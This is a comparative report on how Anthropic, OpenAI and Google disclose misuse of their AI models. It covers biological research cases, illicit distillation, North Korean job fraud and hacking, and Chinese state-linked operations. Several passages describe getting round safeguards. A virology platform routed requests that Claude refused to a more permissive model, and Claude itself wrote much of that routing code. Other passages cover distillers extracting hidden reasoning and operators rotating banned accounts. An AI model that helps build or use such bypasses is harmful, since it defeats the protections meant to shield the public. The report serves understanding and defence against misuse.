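Anthropic is more cautious in the biological section, which describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could serve medicine or weapons. The scientists usually reached Claude through intermediaries that hid their location. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, or claim that the scientists intended harm. Its filters confined one project to weaker models, where Claude gave mostly clerical help. The filters are designed to target known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, so they largely allowed the two toxin projects, which concerned new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. In a 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic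 found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude.

Anthropic also wrote that, "to our knowledge", no private company had publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. OpenAI's October 2025 report had chapters on hacking, scams, authoritarian abuses and influence operations, but none on biology. Google's trackers mainly cover hackers, influence operations and distillation. These reports are consistent with Anthropic's claim but cannot establish it, because it covers every private company, including those that sell synthetic DNA. OpenAI and Google address biological risk in the safety documents they publish with new models, but these mostly report tests of what a model can do, while Anthropic's cases concern what users tried to do with one.

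### Illicit distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledged. Illicit distillation is done covertly to train a rival model.

Google and OpenAI both complained in February 2026 about distillation attacks, which clone their AI models. Google called the attacks intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told American lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Anthropic named three Chinese companies over such attacks later that month and seven in September, including the first three.

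On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt in July to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide from users. In *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reported that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. The table gives the scale each company reported.

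| Disclosure | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Companies and researchers in general | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
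| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days |
| | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot, for part of the activity | About 15,000 users by 28 July |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies' problems, because some count requests and others count exchanges or users, and they cover different periods. Anthropic's own totals also cover different periods. Alibaba's exchanges averaged about 1.6 million a day over three months, and DeepSeek's about 860,000 a day over two weeks, so the daily rates were much closer than the totals.

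The evidence for the accusations also varies. Anthropic attributed its September campaigns with high confidence and described how each company obtained and used the answers. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding more information "for security reasons". The American government has made similar accusations. ASIS International reported that an April memo from the White House alleged an industrial-scale Chinese campaign. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies.

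These accounts of what the harvested answers were for come mainly from the accusers. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article included no reply, and Anthropic's September report contains no response from any of the seven accused companies.

Critics can argue that distillation is a commercial dispute, because copying a model mainly harms its developer's business, whereas using one to steal or spy harms other people. OpenAI's complaint about free-riding fits that description. The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft, presumably because both had trained their models on material they did not own.

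The companies answer that distillation, or copying a model by training another on its outputs, also endangers the public because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote that, in its own research, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI made a similar argument in November, called for American legislation, and disclosed that it had banned up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week. OpenAI had also trained copies of one base model on different data, and those trained on full reasoning generally did better on hacking benchmarks than those trained only on summaries and final answers.

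That experiment supports the claim that valuable abilities transfer. It does not show that the resulting model must be unsafe, since its developer could add safeguards. Neither company connected a distilled model to a particular attack. The danger to the public is plausible, but the companies infer it from what such models could do.

Some of the conduct is misuse in the ordinary sense, whatever one thinks of copying a competitor's model. The networks that supplied access used stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, which harms their owners. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. The forwarded material included working passwords and surveillance footage.

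### Why the companies' emphasis differs

The best-documented explanation for these differences is that companies find misuse where they look for it. Anthropic's first biological investigation began when a filter for dangerous biology blocked a grant application. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests what models can do, developed new tests for targeting and weapons engineering alongside the September report. OpenAI and Google may also find such activity and choose not to publish it, so its absence from their reports does not mean it isn't happening on their platforms.

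The companies' products and users probably also affect which harms they report. Many of Anthropic's surveillance and weapons cases involve long software projects, which suit Claude Code, while OpenAI's scam and influence cases involve a lot of writing, translation and editing. But OpenAI also sells programming tools, and Claude wrote plenty of propaganda, so products cannot explain the whole difference.

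Staff background may also help explain which harms each company reports, though the evidence is thin. Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, is the first-named author of OpenAI's February 2025 report, and OpenAI has published on influence operations more steadily than on any other harm. GTIG draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. The teams might naturally pursue what they know best, but neither company has given this as its reason for choosing cases.

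A company's access rules affect which users it treats as offenders. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, so it could act without proving that the research was malicious. 新浪网's *OpenAI 突然封了中国某大厂的海外账户* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI and Google both served Chinese companies' overseas branches but differed greatly in how strictly they policed them. The same customer could therefore appear in one company's enforcement records while remaining an ordinary client of the other.

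Commercial and political interests may also affect which harms a company reports. In its June 2026 report on the data-centre campaigns, OpenAI called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Its distillation disclosures accompanied requests for government action against competitors. Anthropic used its biological cases to argue for giving advanced biological abilities only to verified users, which is also a policy about how it sells its models. The motive is an inference, since a company that sincerely feared these harms would have reason to publish the same cases and ask for the same measures.

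## North Korean, Chinese and other actors that appear in more than one company's reports

The three companies rarely describe the same people under the same names, which makes their reports hard to compare. Two reports may overlap because both companies found the same group, because different people ran the same type of scheme, or because one operation used several companies' models. For example, all three companies have described North Korean job fraud, but none has shown that it was watching the same workers as the others.

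### North Korean job fraud

In this scheme, North Koreans use false identities to get remote jobs, mostly in software, at foreign companies. Helpers in the employer's country often keep the work laptop running, so the worker seems to log in from there. The wages help fund the North Korean government, which is under international sanctions. The FBI puts the proceeds at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025).

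Anthropic found that the North Korean workers used Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews and do the work once hired. About 80 per cent of their use was consistent with their already having jobs. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 per cent of the activity, and interview preparation 10 per cent. Anthropic wrote that the workers did not appear able to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy, and Anthropic argued that AI had removed this limit.

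The usage figures record what the workers asked for but don't measure what they could have done alone, and many competent programmers also have models write their code. Anthropic's examples, which include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley face meant, are stronger evidence of dependence. But these prompts are simulated, and Anthropic did not say how many accounts asked anything similar. The examples make it plausible that some workers relied heavily on Claude, but they can't establish that AI has replaced training across the whole programme.

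OpenAI described the same type of scheme in February and June 2025 but was more cautious about attribution. It could not determine the actors' locations or nationalities, and said only that their behaviour matched what others had publicly attributed to North Korea. The accounts in the February report had used ChatGPT to write résumés, invent people to vouch for applicants, and make excuses for avoiding video calls. In June, OpenAI distinguished core operators, who tried to automate job applications, from people they may have hired as contractors to apply for jobs and operate equipment, including in the United States.

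Google's account, from January 2025, is the shortest. It describes a North Korean group using Gemini to draft cover letters and to research salaries and jobs on LinkedIn. Google acknowledged that many of these topics are common among job seekers, and the requests looked suspicious mainly because Google already knew who was making them.

Google mostly described the job search, OpenAI the false identities and helpers, and Anthropic the work after hiring. Together, the reports give a fuller description of the scheme, but they cannot be combined to count the workers involved. The companies may have been watching different teams, or may have chosen to describe different parts of similar activity.

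### North Korean hacking

In a related campaign, known as Contagious Interview, North Korean hackers pose as employers and give software developers coding tests that contain malware. The group opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before any prompts were sent, and the group abandoned the other two. The hackers had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic also listed the group's other names, including Google's label, UNC5342, so readers can connect the two companies' reports on it.

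Google has published more than the other two companies on North Korean hackers. In November 2025 it reported that North Korean actors were among those misusing Gemini at every stage of their operations. One of them, UNC1069, steals cryptocurrency and used Gemini to research digital wallets and write deceptive messages. By May 2026, Google had seen another North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI.

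The Korean-language malware operators that OpenAI reported in October 2025 may belong to one of these groups or to neither. Their language alone is poor evidence of a link to North Korea, since South Koreans also write in Korean, but OpenAI also noted similarities to a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had linked to North Korea.

Anthropic's September 2026 report has no North Korean case, which shows at most that Anthropic did not select one or did not recognise one. North Koreans may still have been using Claude. Anthropic published only selected cases and had already described the job scheme a year earlier, and automatic bans like those in the Contagious Interview case would leave little to report. Google still included North Korea among the governments whose hackers were using AI in late 2025, and reported APT45's activity the following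 May.

### Chinese operations and their ties to the state

Hultquist of GTIG told The Record that states' uses of Gemini are hard to compare (*nation state hackers using gemini for malicious campaigns*). North Korea and Iran adopted AI early to improve social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), while Chinese actors were developing various agentic uses. The Chinese cases are also hard to compare because the companies link them to the Chinese state in different ways.

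OpenAI's February 2026 case on "cyber special operations" was based on a single ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly used ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

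OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, but the posts drew little attention and the YouTube videos had single-digit views. The user's reports also said that the operation had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that it ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own systems. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public evidence, such as false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death that spread in 2023. The figures for staff and accounts are less certain because they rest mainly on the user's reports.

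Anthropic described similar work in September 2026 in its GTG-14021 case, which covers three operations it linked to municipal police and state security bodies. In one, a local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and then wrote a manual on using AI for this work. The operators also monitored the X account of Li Ying, the dissident targeted in the harassment efforts that OpenAI's user had described. A shared target is weak evidence of a shared operation, because many Chinese security bodies have reason to watch Li.

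Anthropic called GTG-10007 an espionage operation but named no state sponsor. The operators were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. One operator had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. One of its automated systems searched network equipment for flaws and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

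Some of the group's activity looks like state work. It ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public material, including from American military websites, and Anthropic found that the collection matched Chinese state intelligence priorities. But all of the group's hands-on break-ins were against targets in China, which a Chinese foreign intelligence service would have less reason to attack. The operators could have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building skills for future employers.

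In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that APT27, which Google described as a "PRC-nexus" (China-connected) group, had used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing devices. GTIG inferred from the application's settings that it was probably for a network of relays that hides where an intrusion comes from. GTIG did not restate its evidence for the group's connection to China.

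The table compares these attributions and adds two surveillance cases reported by Anthropic: GTG-14022, which monitored public opinion and dissidents, and GTG-14010, which tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

| Case | Who the company thinks was responsible | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "cyber special operations" | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | None given |
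| Anthropic, GTG-14021 | People linked to municipal police and state security bodies | None given |
| Anthropic, GTG-14022 | A contractor with government clients | Medium |
| Anthropic, GTG-14010 | A contractor for state security | Low |
| Anthropic, GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, with no sponsor named | "Likely" in Changsha |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, APT27 | A group connected to China | None given |

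Anthropic's two contractor cases are the most useful to an outsider because Anthropic distinguishes judging that the work served the Chinese state from judging that a state body did it. "PRC-nexus" can cover either, so counting all six cases as Chinese government operations would claim more than the companies do.

### Why the same group is hard to recognise

The companies' labels refer to different things. Anthropic's GTG numbers cover only activity on its own models, while Google uses its APT and UNC labels to track hackers wherever they operate. OpenAI's nicknames, such as "Date Bait" for the dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, usually refer to one operation rather than the people behind it. A single hacking group could therefore have one APT number at Google and several GTG numbers at Anthropic without readers knowing. Anthropic also apparently changed one of its own labels, from GTG-1002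 in November 2025 to GTG-10002 in its September 2026 report.

Readers can connect two labels for the same group only if someone publishes the link or enough technical evidence to establish it. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group that Google calls APT29, so anyone looking for the same hackers in Google's trackers has to translate the name twice. Anthropic described its evidence as "consistent with" that link, which is weaker than saying that the two are the same, and GTG-20006 might be only one part of the larger group.

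OpenAI's first misuse report, in February 2024, described a Russian group that had used ChatGPT to research satellite communications and radar. OpenAI used Microsoft's name for the group, Forest Blizzard. Google calls it APT28 and reported that it later used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. Readers need both companies' reports to see that the same group used AI for background research and later in live malware.

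### One operation using several models

The dating-app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 used models from different companies for different jobs. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the invented personas in two weeks. A smaller model from another provider suggested replies for the paid human workers and helped screen photos and voices, and a third model produced profile pictures. The picture model's provider would have had little reason to suspect fraud from its own records. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the providers involved.

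Operators can also use a second model to get around refusals. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a platform gave virologists covert access to American models. Its developer built a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. No one could tell from Claude's refusals alone whether the researchers eventually got an answer.

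In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that threat actors were experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 past software flaws, packaged as an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code. GTIG did not say whether they had used the add-on with Claude itself.

### Tips and shared findings

In the best-documented tip between two of the companies, OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated activity in Kenya and found one person using Claude to write batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The operation reached only Category One on the Breakout Scale, so the tip mattered mainly because it showed that one company's records can lead another to an operation.

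Anthropic has also shared its findings on the virology platform with affected AI companies and government authorities, and told other developers when it found weapons projects using their models. Its systems for matching accounts to known threats rely on outside intelligence. Anthropic first found the North Korean job-fraud accounts through public reporting, then traced more through private sharing partnerships.

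The companies also have a formal channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic credited the Kenyan tip only to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the tip went through the Forum.

The three companies' reports share some vocabulary, such as the Breakout Scale and MITRE ATT&CK, but they don't follow a common format. Neither system records whether two companies are describing the same actor. A shared identifier for each actor would help, but the companies would first have to agree on attribution, and publishing a link too early could show the actor how the companies found it.

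### Whether bans only move actors elsewhere

Several of these cases suggest that a ban or refusal changes which model an actor uses but does not stop the operation. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and its operators had Chinese models that no American company could switch off. The virology platform's developer regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected further attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that some actors had automated registering new accounts, so losing one does little to disrupt them.

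Supporters of bans can reply that an actor who loses access to the best model may work more slowly and get worse results, even if another model is available. Anthropic's filters, for example, left a bird-flu researcher with mostly clerical help from weaker models. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies accused of illicit distillation, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. These examples concern filters more than bans, but the reasoning is similar.

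Investigations also produce information that can remain useful after a company bans the accounts. By the time OpenAI banned the "cyber special operations" user, it had learned enough to find related posts and fake profiles on other platforms. Sharing such findings can make it harder for operators to use the next platform, although this works poorly against models they run on their own computers.

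Anthropic kept the Contagious Interview group from using four Claude accounts, but the campaign continued and, according to outside researchers, went on to compromise more than 140 victims. Bans can clearly deny an actor a particular company's help. Their effect on total harm is much less certain, because a company usually learns what a banned actor did next only if it recognises the actor again or another company passes on a tip.
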